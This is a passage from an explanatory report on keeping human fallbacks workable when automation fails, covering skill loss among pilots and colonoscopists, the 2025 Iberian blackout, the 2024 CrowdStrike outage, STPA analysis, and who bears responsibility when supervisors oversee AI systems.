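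Suspending service early reduces the number of vehicles that can request help. In the example, six agents can keep up with only about 66 vehicles at the blackout rate, so the company would have to take more than 900 off the road. It would have to do so within minutes, before the queue forms, which is a reason to set a trigger in advance, such as a report of a power cut or a limit on the average wait. Zoox described a similar approach in a letter published with Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Zoox says it tracks how busy its agents are and will make fewer robotaxis available or bring in more staff if the agents become overloaded.

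An early pause works only if the cars can park without remote help, and it deprives people of transport when they may need it most. It can also come too late, even with a forecast. Before a storm on 18 November 2026, Waymo tracked the weather and reduced its fleet, then paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The smaller fleet probably meant fewer stranded cars than in the blackout, though floods and dark signals are too different for a fair comparison. For a company that can't staff for the worst surge, an occasional unnecessary pause is safer than a late or missed one, because passengers can often find another ride, while an ambulance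 behind a stalled car may have no other route.

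## Keeping skills that the automation no longer exercises

Any fallback in which a person takes over assumes the person can still do the work. Deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task because automation now does it, undermines that assumption. Bainbridge expected deskilling in operators who mostly watch the automation, but some skills last much longer than others. Hand skills, such as holding an aircraft's height and speed, differ from diagnostic judgement, such as working out which instrument is wrong. People who have only ever worked with the automation may never have learned either kind of skill.

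### What pilots forget first

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand skills had held up well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. US rules reflect the difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

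Airline pilots today fly often, but automation does much of the flying. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew by hand, navigated by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, and dealt with three instrument failures. The researchers had disabled the automatic warnings for those failures without telling the pilots.

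| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Hold assigned altitudes on arrival, flying by hand | Pilots missed 10 of 96, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot |
| Navigate without the flight computer | Only one of the 16 made no significant error |
| Deal with a faulty altimeter | All 16 remarked on a problem, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Deal with false airspeed on every display | All 16 remarked on a problem, but 15 came close to a stall |

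The difference in the first row could be due to chance. The navigation errors were more serious. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven were at least two nautical miles off in locating the point where they had to abandon the landing.

The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447. When the stall warning came, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

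The experiment shows what these pilots could not do, but Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores from which to measure how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following the automation's work closely may preserve the skill, or less skilled pilots may be more easily distracted.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

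The best-known evidence of lost diagnostic skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off depending on the date.

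The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

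But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested this increase in workload as another possible cause (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

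The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the share of men rose, which should have pushed the rate up. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall. They could not adjust for the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel because they had no data on it. The rate fell most at the two centres where it was initially highest, which could happen if those centres had started with an unusually good three months.

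Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI in the first. The AI may have only partly made up for lost skill, or a change in workload or patients may have lowered detection in both groups. The study did not include similar centres that had not yet introduced AI, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### Later studies that found no loss

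In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how many found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
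| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, but not with the 31% fall estimated in Poland. The Norwegian measure excludes smaller polyps, so it would not detect a loss that affected only those.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on that explanation. At a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, detection without AI did not decline over three years. However, the study covered only one hospital, and three years of added experience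 could have hidden a loss of skill.

Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven. A hospital that needs its doctors to work without AI should measure how well they do so, rather than assume that their skills have or haven't declined.

### Skills that newcomers never acquire

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but once it was removed they did not do significantly better than before. All of them had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the study doesn't show what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI agents for unfamiliar work may never develop the basic skills they need to supervise it. Casner and colleagues caution that their reassuring result for hand skills depends on thorough early training, which all 16 pilots said they had received.

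An organisation can lose a skill through staff turnover even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a plant has 20 operators who learned to run it by hand, and each year two retire and people who know only the automated plant replace them. After five years, half the operators have never had the skill, so a refresher course cannot restore it.

Newcomers can learn the manual task first and start using the automation only after passing a test without it. This lengthens training, and their work may be worse in the meantime. Passing the test once is not enough. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, David Woods told a pilots' forum in 2012 that initial training was getting easier while the long-term growth of expertise lagged behind.

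### Aviation's guidance on manual flying

Aviation has the most developed guidance on keeping manual skills. In 2013, the FAA changed its training rules for US airlines to emphasise manual handling and add stall recovery. Required training now includes flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds non-binding advice that pilots should be able to fly an entire flight by hand, and that airlines should encourage them to practise on ordinary flights, at least occasionally for a whole departure and arrival. The captain decides when, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The guidance warns against blanket rules, such as never flying manually at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

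*Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, is also advisory but more cautious about practice with passengers on board. EASA asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise, and to use recorded flight data to weigh the benefits against any loss of precision. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

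Airlines often fall short of the guidance. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines, 30% of whom admitted knowing little about their pilots' manual proficiency. Respondents described airlines that discourage or prohibit manual flying on passenger flights, and pilots who avoid it because they fear that the flight-data system will flag their deviations. The sample is small, but the fear points to a conflict between encouraging manual flying and monitoring those deviations, as EASA wants airlines to do. An airline could let pilots declare a practice segment in advance and use minor deviations in it for training rather than discipline.

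### Ways to keep skills, and what they cost

Scheduled manual work exercises skills under real conditions, but it can make results worse while people practise. In the simulator, pilots missed about 10% of their assigned altitudes when flying arrivals by hand, compared with 2% on autopilot. A gap that large, if real, may do little harm in clear, quiet airspace but could bring aircraft too close together in heavy traffic. Practising only in easy conditions limits the danger but leaves pilots less prepared for difficult ones.

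What people switch off also matters. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew without the autopilot but with the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two practised without either. Following the flight director gives pilots practice in controlling the aircraft by hand, but Casner and colleagues doubt that it maintains their skill at scanning the instruments.

Simulators let people practise failures that would be too dangerous to create on the job. Sessions cost money and take staff off duty, and a failure that appears in every one stops being a surprise. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the others, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults. The FAA recommends unexpected scenarios, such as a hand-flown approach from 20 miles out with no flight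 director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. Simpler computer-based simulators may be enough for navigation and diagnosis, which would make frequent practice cheaper.

Having people handle some cases without the automation suits work that arrives as separate decisions, such as reading scans. How much this worsens results depends on who does the work. At the Norwegian detection rates, the less experienced doctors would find polyps in about eight fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies without AI than with it. The study found no significant drop for the experienced doctors.

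Doctors also need feedback on the cases they do unassisted. In Poland, 47% of the examinations in the second period were done without AI. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. A hospital could keep the AI's marks hidden until the doctor has inspected a stretch of bowel, then show them while the doctor can still go back. The doctor would get practice and immediate feedback, and the patient would keep most of the AI's benefit, but each examination would take longer. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

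Rotation moves people between supervising automation and doing the work themselves for days or weeks at a time. It requires that some work still be done manually. If a plant has 12 operators and one manually run unit that needs two people, each operator can spend one week in six there. The plant has to train everyone for both jobs, and people returning to the automated unit need time to catch up. Relief pilots on long flights may also get few chances to fly by hand, and the FAA advises giving them regular time at the controls.

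### Deciding what the fallback plan may rely on

The first step is to list every skill that the fallback plan assumes, including the thinking that goes with each physical action. "The operator takes manual control" is too vague to practise or test. Suppose a chemical plant's plan is for operators to steady a reactor by hand if its controller fails, and then shut it down. The plant might start with this schedule:

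| Skill the plan assumes | Practice | First interval to try | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady the temperature by hand | Real plant, in quiet periods | Six months | Keep it within limits for ten minutes |
| Tell a failed sensor from a real temperature rise | Simulator, with varied faults | One month | Diagnose a fault they have not practised |
| Recall the shutdown sequence | Drill without on-screen prompts | One month | Complete it in order and on time |

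The intervals are guesses, shorter for the thinking skills because pilots had lost much of theirs after four months. To replace them with measured intervals, the plant has to test people at different times after their last practice. Suppose the plan allows operators to fail 10% of the time, and tests find failure rates of 4% after one month, 9% after three and 22% after six. Operators would then need to practise at least every three months, and even that would leave only one percentage point for responses that are correct but too late.

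The test should come at the end of the interval, before any refresher, and without warning. The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* argues that human oversight rules should likewise require people to show that they can override the system. If 29 operators take the test and all pass, the true failure rate is probably below 10%, because a rate of 10% would produce 29 straight passes less than 5% of the time. If one fails, the plant needs 46 results in total, with no other failures, to support the same conclusion.

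Routine work usually provides too few cases to show whether one person's skill has declined. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a single doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 of that doctor's unassisted colonoscopies from before the change and 820 from after. Testing the doctor on recorded examinations with known polyps can show a decline sooner, but it doesn't test how well the doctor handles the instrument.

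If people keep failing, or the plant cannot afford the practice, the plan cannot rely on that skill. For example, if operators cannot reliably tell a failed sensor from a real temperature rise, the plant could install a third, independent sensor, or shut down automatically whenever two sensors disagree. Automatic shutdown will sometimes stop a healthy process, so the owner has to weigh the lost production against the cost of keeping operators in practice.

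## Preparing for events outside the design

Operators can practise only for failures that someone has thought of, and nobody can write procedures for unforeseen ones. But a designer can still decide how much capacity to hold in reserve, how far one failure can spread, and what people may do when the procedures no longer fit. These decisions mainly concern graceful extensibility, one of Woods's four meanings of resilience.

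### Four abilities and three ways to fail

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist and one of the founders of resilience engineering, breaks resilience down into four abilities. In the control room of a power grid, they might take these forms:

- **Respond:** Operators have equipment that they can switch on in time, and permission to use it.
- **Monitor:** The screens show how much reserve is left, as well as whether voltage and frequency are normal.
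- **Anticipate:** Planners work out what a sunny day with low demand could do to the grid before it arrives.
- **Learn:** Engineers investigate small, harmless disconnections and correct the settings behind them.

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe three ways in which systems fail at their limits. One is decompensation, in which a system runs out of capacity to respond while disturbances keep coming. On a power grid, automatic equipment may hold the voltage steady by using up its reserve, so the voltage looks normal until the reserve is gone.

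In the second pattern, people or units work at cross-purposes, each doing something that makes sense locally but harms the whole. Stephens, Woods and colleagues studied this in a hospital in *Colliding Dilemmas*. For example, a ward that keeps a bed free for its own emergencies may leave a patient waiting in the emergency department. Automated systems can also interfere with a flight crew's work, according to a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents cited in *When AI agents misbehave* (Woods, 2025).

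The third pattern is relying on methods that worked in the past after conditions have changed. Control room operators may follow their emergency plan perfectly and still fail because the plan was written for a different emergency.

### The Iberian blackout

All three patterns appeared on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes this as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

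Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power plants and coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

In the half hour before the collapse, power and frequency on the grid twice began to swing. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol, reducing the flow from Spain to France, switching lines back on, and setting a direct-current link between the countries to a fixed flow. These measures stopped the swings but lightened the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and someone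 had to decide to connect the rest and then do so.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise, and large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
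| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid has collapsed |

An operator who reacted to the Granada disconnection had 22 seconds before Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism, and even one who reacted to the first rise in voltage had only 79 seconds.

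Spanish rules made the cascade worse by having renewable plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A plant absorbing 20 units at full output would absorb only 10 at half output, even if the grid needed more. Every plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the grid was decompensating, losing its ability to hold the voltage down as rising voltage disconnected more plants.

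The plants disconnected to protect their own equipment, which endangered the grid they all depended on. Some did so at voltages they should have tolerated. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts when the Granada transformer disconnected. That was below the 435 kilovolts Spain allowed, and even below Portugal's limit of 420.

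The emergency plans were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. As designed, they automatically disconnected customers to restore the balance between supply and demand, but disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel's simulations indicated that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe.

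Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blamed generators for absorbing less reactive power than the rules required. It said it had planned the day on the assumption that they would comply, and that its own reactors worked correctly. The panel found that several conventional generators did fall short. According to pv magazine, it also found that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were providing. That is a monitoring problem, whoever was at fault for the shortfall.

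### Restoring power over 16 hours

The grid collapsed in seconds, but restoring it took until the next morning. ENTSO-E (2025) gives a preliminary timeline of the restoration. Operators re-energised a line from France 11 minutes after the collapse and the connection with Morocco 20 minutes after that. Meanwhile, several Spanish hydroelectric plants began a black start, starting up without power from the grid. Portugal's two plants capable of this failed at first and succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain reached Portugal at 18:36. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4:00. By 7:00, 99.95% of Spanish demand was back, according to Red Eléctrica.

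Having two ways to restart the grid mattered because neither was dependable everywhere. Black starts failed in several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Phone systems also failed at distribution companies and power plants. Small solar installations that nobody could control made it hard to keep the first restored areas stable.

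The panel's voluntary recommendations address all four of Hollnagel's abilities. It advises grid operators to switch reactors automatically (respond), display available reactive power reserves (monitor), include rapid voltage changes in their emergency plans (anticipate), and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days (learn). For restoration, it recommends realistic black-start tests and joint exercises at least every three years, and 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks. Learning had already been slow, since Power Magazine reports that a 2024 grid failure in southeast Europe had very similar root causes.

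### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole computer. The update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because the test versions accepted any value for the 21st. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

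CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most computers that could not start could not download the correction. Someone usually had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. Encrypted computers also required a recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had also crashed. A hospital with 3,000 crashed computers and ten technicians, each spending ten minutes per computer, would need 50 hours to repair them all, a backlog much like that of the San Francisco robotaxis.

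Hospitals went back to using paper, as did many family doctors in England, who lost access to appointments and patient records and used paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent visits and procedures so its staff could concentrate on urgent care. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who had been scanning hospital networks from outside, found disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked the findings with the hospitals.

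Staff at some airports wrote boarding passes by hand, which got passengers through the gate but could not replace the software that matches crews to flights. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking system could not catch up with all the changes. Other large US airlines recovered much sooner, so the faulty update does not fully explain Delta's losses. A manual method that works for one flight may fail for thousands, which suggests that manual modes should be tested at the scale of a full day's work.

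### Why identical backups add little

Falcon was itself a safeguard, and many organisations had installed it on both their main computers and their backups. The update therefore caused a common-cause failure.

Suppose a control system and its backup each fail once in 100 times when needed. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But if one failure in ten has a shared cause that disables both, the chance of losing both is:

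0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108, or about one in 925

A third copy with the same shared cause improves this only to about one in 1,000. If the owner instead adds a completely different backup, such as a manual valve that fails one time in 20, and it shares no causes with the other two, all three fail together about once in 18,500 times. The valve fails five times as often as a third copy would, but adding it makes total failure about 18 times less likely than adding the copy.

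Backups that seem different can share a power supply, a vendor or a maintenance crew. Two control rooms that rely on the same AI model may make the same mistake at the same time. Designers can look for such links by asking, for each component, update and data source, what would stop working if it failed everywhere at once.

### Practical measures and their costs

Spare capacity helps only if it can be used in time. At 12:32, Spain had 42% of its reactor capacity in reserve, but operators could not connect it in the 79 seconds available, so most of it was useless. Automatic switching makes such a reserve usable, but a faulty controller could then switch the equipment at the wrong time.

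Looser coupling puts delays or barriers between parts so that problems spread more slowly. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of computers first, and stopped when they crashed, roughly 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. It adopted staged releases afterwards, though computers in later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack. A customer can also stagger updates itself by updating its backup computers a day after the main ones.

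With staged loss of function, a designer decides in advance the order in which to shut functions down. A hospital might stop online booking first, then billing, and allergy and medication records last. Staff need to be told clearly about each loss, for the reason Bainbridge gave. Designers also have to update the order as the system changes. For example, emergency schemes that cut off whole districts to reduce demand can now also cut off rooftop solar panels, which removes generation the grid needs.

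Manual modes require equipment as well as skills. A hospital that plans to work on paper needs printed forms, a recent copy of its medication records and a way to carry test results between departments. It also needs someone to enter the paper records afterwards, because a dose missing from the restored record could be given again.

Authority to improvise lets people depart from a procedure that no longer fits. US aviation rules let a captain break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. But improvisation can do harm, as when Knight Capital's staff removed working code and spread a fault to seven more servers. A sensible limit is to let people take reversible steps immediately but require them to tell the other units what they are doing, so that units are less likely to work against each other.

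### Finding unsafe interactions with STPA

Some events fall outside the design only because nobody looked for them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as intended. It could be applied, for example, to a small waterworks where an AI recommends chlorine doses and an operator approves each change.

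1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is customers falling ill. The hazards, meaning states of the system that can lead to the loss, are too little chlorine in the water and too much.
2. **Draw who controls what.** A sensor at the plant's outlet measures the chlorine. The AI uses the reading to recommend a dose. The operator sees the reading and the recommendation, and commands the pump.
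3. **List the unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe. The table does this for the operator's approval.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** The analyst looks for reasons why a competent operator or a working AI would take the unsafe action.

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator does not give the command | The operator rejects an increase that the water needs |
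| The operator gives it when it is dangerous | The operator approves a cut after a storm |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The operator approves an increase after dirty water has left the plant |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The operator leaves a temporary high dose running for days |

In the second row, a storm washes organic matter into the river, and some of it keeps using up chlorine in the pipes beyond the sensor. The sensor correctly shows a normal level. The AI, trained mostly on data from dry weather, recommends a small cut in the chlorine dose. The operator sees the same normal reading and approves. Homes at the far end of the network then receive water with too little chlorine, even though nothing has broken.

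The waterworks could add a sensor at the far end and prevent the AI from reducing the dose below a set minimum in stormy weather. Training the operator to be more careful would do little, because all the evidence on the screen supported reducing the dose.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the owner still has to decide which ones justify the expense. It also depends on what the analysts know. For example, someone has to know that stormy water uses up chlorine in the pipes. STPA therefore reduces the number of unforeseen events but doesn't eliminate them.

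### Guidance for AI in critical infrastructure

Nine cybersecurity and law-enforcement bodies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

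The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Each AI-enabled process should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control at thresholds set in advance. Operators should learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, including their own senses. To keep an AI from becoming a route for attackers, the plant should send data out to it instead of giving it permanent access to the control network.

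The agencies also advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information. Better models weaken that reason, but not the agencies' concerns that an AI's decisions are hard to audit and that it may not meet the safety standards such plants require. The guidance is voluntary and was not written for a cascade like Spain's. A human in the loop would have been too slow there, but connecting a reactor when the voltage is high is simple enough for conventional automation to do in time, without AI. AI can advise operators on slower decisions.

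Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose "bounded autonomy", in which the amount of human control depends on the task. They argue that AI copes with variation like that in its training data but struggles with crises beyond it. Their four modes could apply to a power grid as follows:

| Mode | Where they would use it | Example on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Tasks too fast for people, with built-in safeguards | Reactors connect when the voltage reaches a limit |
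| Human on the loop | Steady running and maintenance forecasts | AI adjusts voltage settings while an operator watches |
| Human in the loop | Restoring service and other high-consequence decisions | An operator approves each area before it gets power |
| Human in command | Crises and disaster recovery | Officials decide which services get power first |

This is more practical than requiring the same oversight for every task, and it lets one system use several modes at once. However, Sharma and Pursiainen base their argument on standards and earlier research and did not test the scheme. Switching between modes may be the hardest part. At 12:32 on the day of the blackout, the swings had stopped and the voltage was within limits, so nobody had an obvious reason to declare a crisis. People can be in command of an event that fast only by setting limits beforehand.

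### The dispute over Safety-II

Hollnagel contrasts two views of safety. In Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and people are mainly a source of error. In Safety-II, it means that as many things as possible go right, which they usually do because people can adjust. Organisations should therefore study ordinary successful work as well as accidents. Similar ideas are called Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance, and Cooper (2020) criticises all three together in *The Emperor has no clothes*.

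Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, makes three main objections. First, Safety-I is a caricature, because engineers have always tried to prevent accidents before they happen. Hospitals, for example, introduce infection control before an outbreak. Second, "things that go right" is too vague to guide a design. A chemical plant can meet its production quota more often while releasing more toxic waste. Third, success can mislead. A hazardous procedure may work for years, and each good result makes people more confident in it without making it safer.

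Another objection is that engineers who depend on human adaptation for safety have not done their job of controlling hazards. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020) attributes this view to Leveson and summarises the reply from resilience engineers, who argue that every design is incomplete, so people will have to fill the gaps whether or not anyone planned for it. Investigators tend to notice these adaptations only when they contribute to an accident.

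According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Hollnagel has also presented Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary, and does not suggest that Safety-I practices hold back progress. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues likewise distinguish central control from "guided adaptability", in which an organisation supports people in adjusting to conditions. These replies answer the criticism that Safety-II would abandon prevention, but not the criticism that it is vague.

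Leveson and the resilience engineers are closer on design than their labels suggest. Leveson also wants systems that allow people to be flexible and handle unexpected events, and her version of safety engineering requires designers to provide for this. She has the stronger case for hazards that engineers already know about. If nurses keep working around a confusing infusion pump, a hospital that praises their resilience is leaving the hazard in place. One remedy is to record each workaround and treat any that recurs as a design fault to fix. The resilience engineers have the stronger case for hazards that nobody has identified, because designers can't remove them in advance.

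Resilience is also hard to measure, because a year without major problems may be due to good preparation or luck. Moerman (2022) applied Woods's theory of graceful extensibility to the introduction of new trains on a railway, but the theory still needs much more testing. Designers can measure some parts of resilience, such as how much reserve capacity is usable within a minute, how long staff can work without a particular system, and how many backups a single update could disable. A bad score identifies something to fix, although good scores would not prove that a system can handle a surprise.

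The same uncertainty makes spare capacity look like waste. Suppose a reserve costs $2 million a year and would prevent a $100 million loss. It pays for itself if the loss would otherwise happen more often than once in 50 years. If experts' estimates range from once in 20 years to once in 200, an owner could justify either buying the reserve or cutting it. The owner can narrow the choice by favouring reserves that are also useful on ordinary days, such as extra staff who train and improve procedures when they are not needed. But those staff must be able to drop that work at once, and managers must not rely on it to meet normal targets.

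## Matching responsibility to real authority

After an accident, investigators, employers and courts ask who should have prevented it. The supervisor is easy to blame because they were on duty and apparently able to act. Whether that blame is fair depends on what the developer and the employer gave the supervisor to work with.

### Conditions for holding a supervisor responsible

A supervisor needs five things before it is fair to hold them responsible for an outcome.

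| Condition | Question to ask | A case where it was missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Could they tell that something was wrong? | The Lion Air pilots had never been told about MCAS |
| Time | Could a competent but slow person have responded within the time budget? | Spanish grid operators had 79 seconds from the first rise in voltage |
| Competence | Had they recently shown that they could do the task? | 15 of 16 Boeing 747 pilots came close to a stall in a simulator when their airspeed readings failed |
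| Power to stop the system | Could they halt or override it themselves? | Knight Capital's monitoring screen could not block orders |
| No penalty for a justified stop | Would the employer back a reasonable stop that proved unnecessary? | Some airline pilots avoid flying by hand for fear that software will flag their deviations |

Someone who lacked any of the first four could have prevented the accident only by luck. Organisations can also give people power in name only. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS.

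The fifth condition matters because a supervisor who can stop the system may have good personal reasons not to. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes social workers who use risk scores in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule a score and a child is harmed, but also blame them if they follow a score that discriminates.

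Htin analyses oversight with the Learned Hand formula, which US courts often use to judge negligence. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose stopping a production line costs $20,000 and an accident would cost $5 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 0.4%. But suppose the supervisor is reprimanded for every unnecessary stop and fired after an accident, and considers being fired 20 times as bad as a reprimand. For the supervisor, stopping is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If a warning indicates a 2% chance, the company should want the line stopped, but the supervisor is better off letting it run. The company can remove this conflict by judging each stop on the evidence available at the time, not on whether the danger turned out to be real.

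### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human who had little control over what an automated system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

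The Uber crash in Tempe is a good test because the design and the operator's behaviour are well documented. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

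| Condition | Did the operator have it? |
|---|---|
| Information | Partly. The road was visible, but the car's own warning came 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Time | Probably, for someone watching the road |
| Competence | Enough to brake, but few people can stay alert through hours of uneventful monitoring |
| Power to stop the system | Yes, by braking or steering |
| No penalty for a justified stop | Unclear, though intervening was the operator's job |

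The operator therefore had more control than Elish's definition implies. Htin attributes the distraction to passive monitoring, which makes attention fade. That explains a wandering mind better than it explains the choice to stream a television show.

Elish's concept fits the distribution of blame better. The operator had no control over Uber's decisions to delay braking, disable the factory-fitted emergency braking and cut staffing. Federal investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Only the operator faced criminal charges. Convicting the operator may have been fair, but it did not correct the design for the next operator.

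### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides duties for "high-risk" AI systems between providers, which develop them or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what providers must build, and its *Article 26* sets out what deployers must arrange. The two articles leave two gaps when measured against the five conditions.

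| Condition | Provider's duty (Article 14) | Deployer's duty (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Enable people to interpret the output, know the system's limits and detect malfunctions | Monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months |
| Time | None stated | None stated |
| Competence | Enable people to understand the system and remain aware of automation bias | Assign oversight to competent, trained people |
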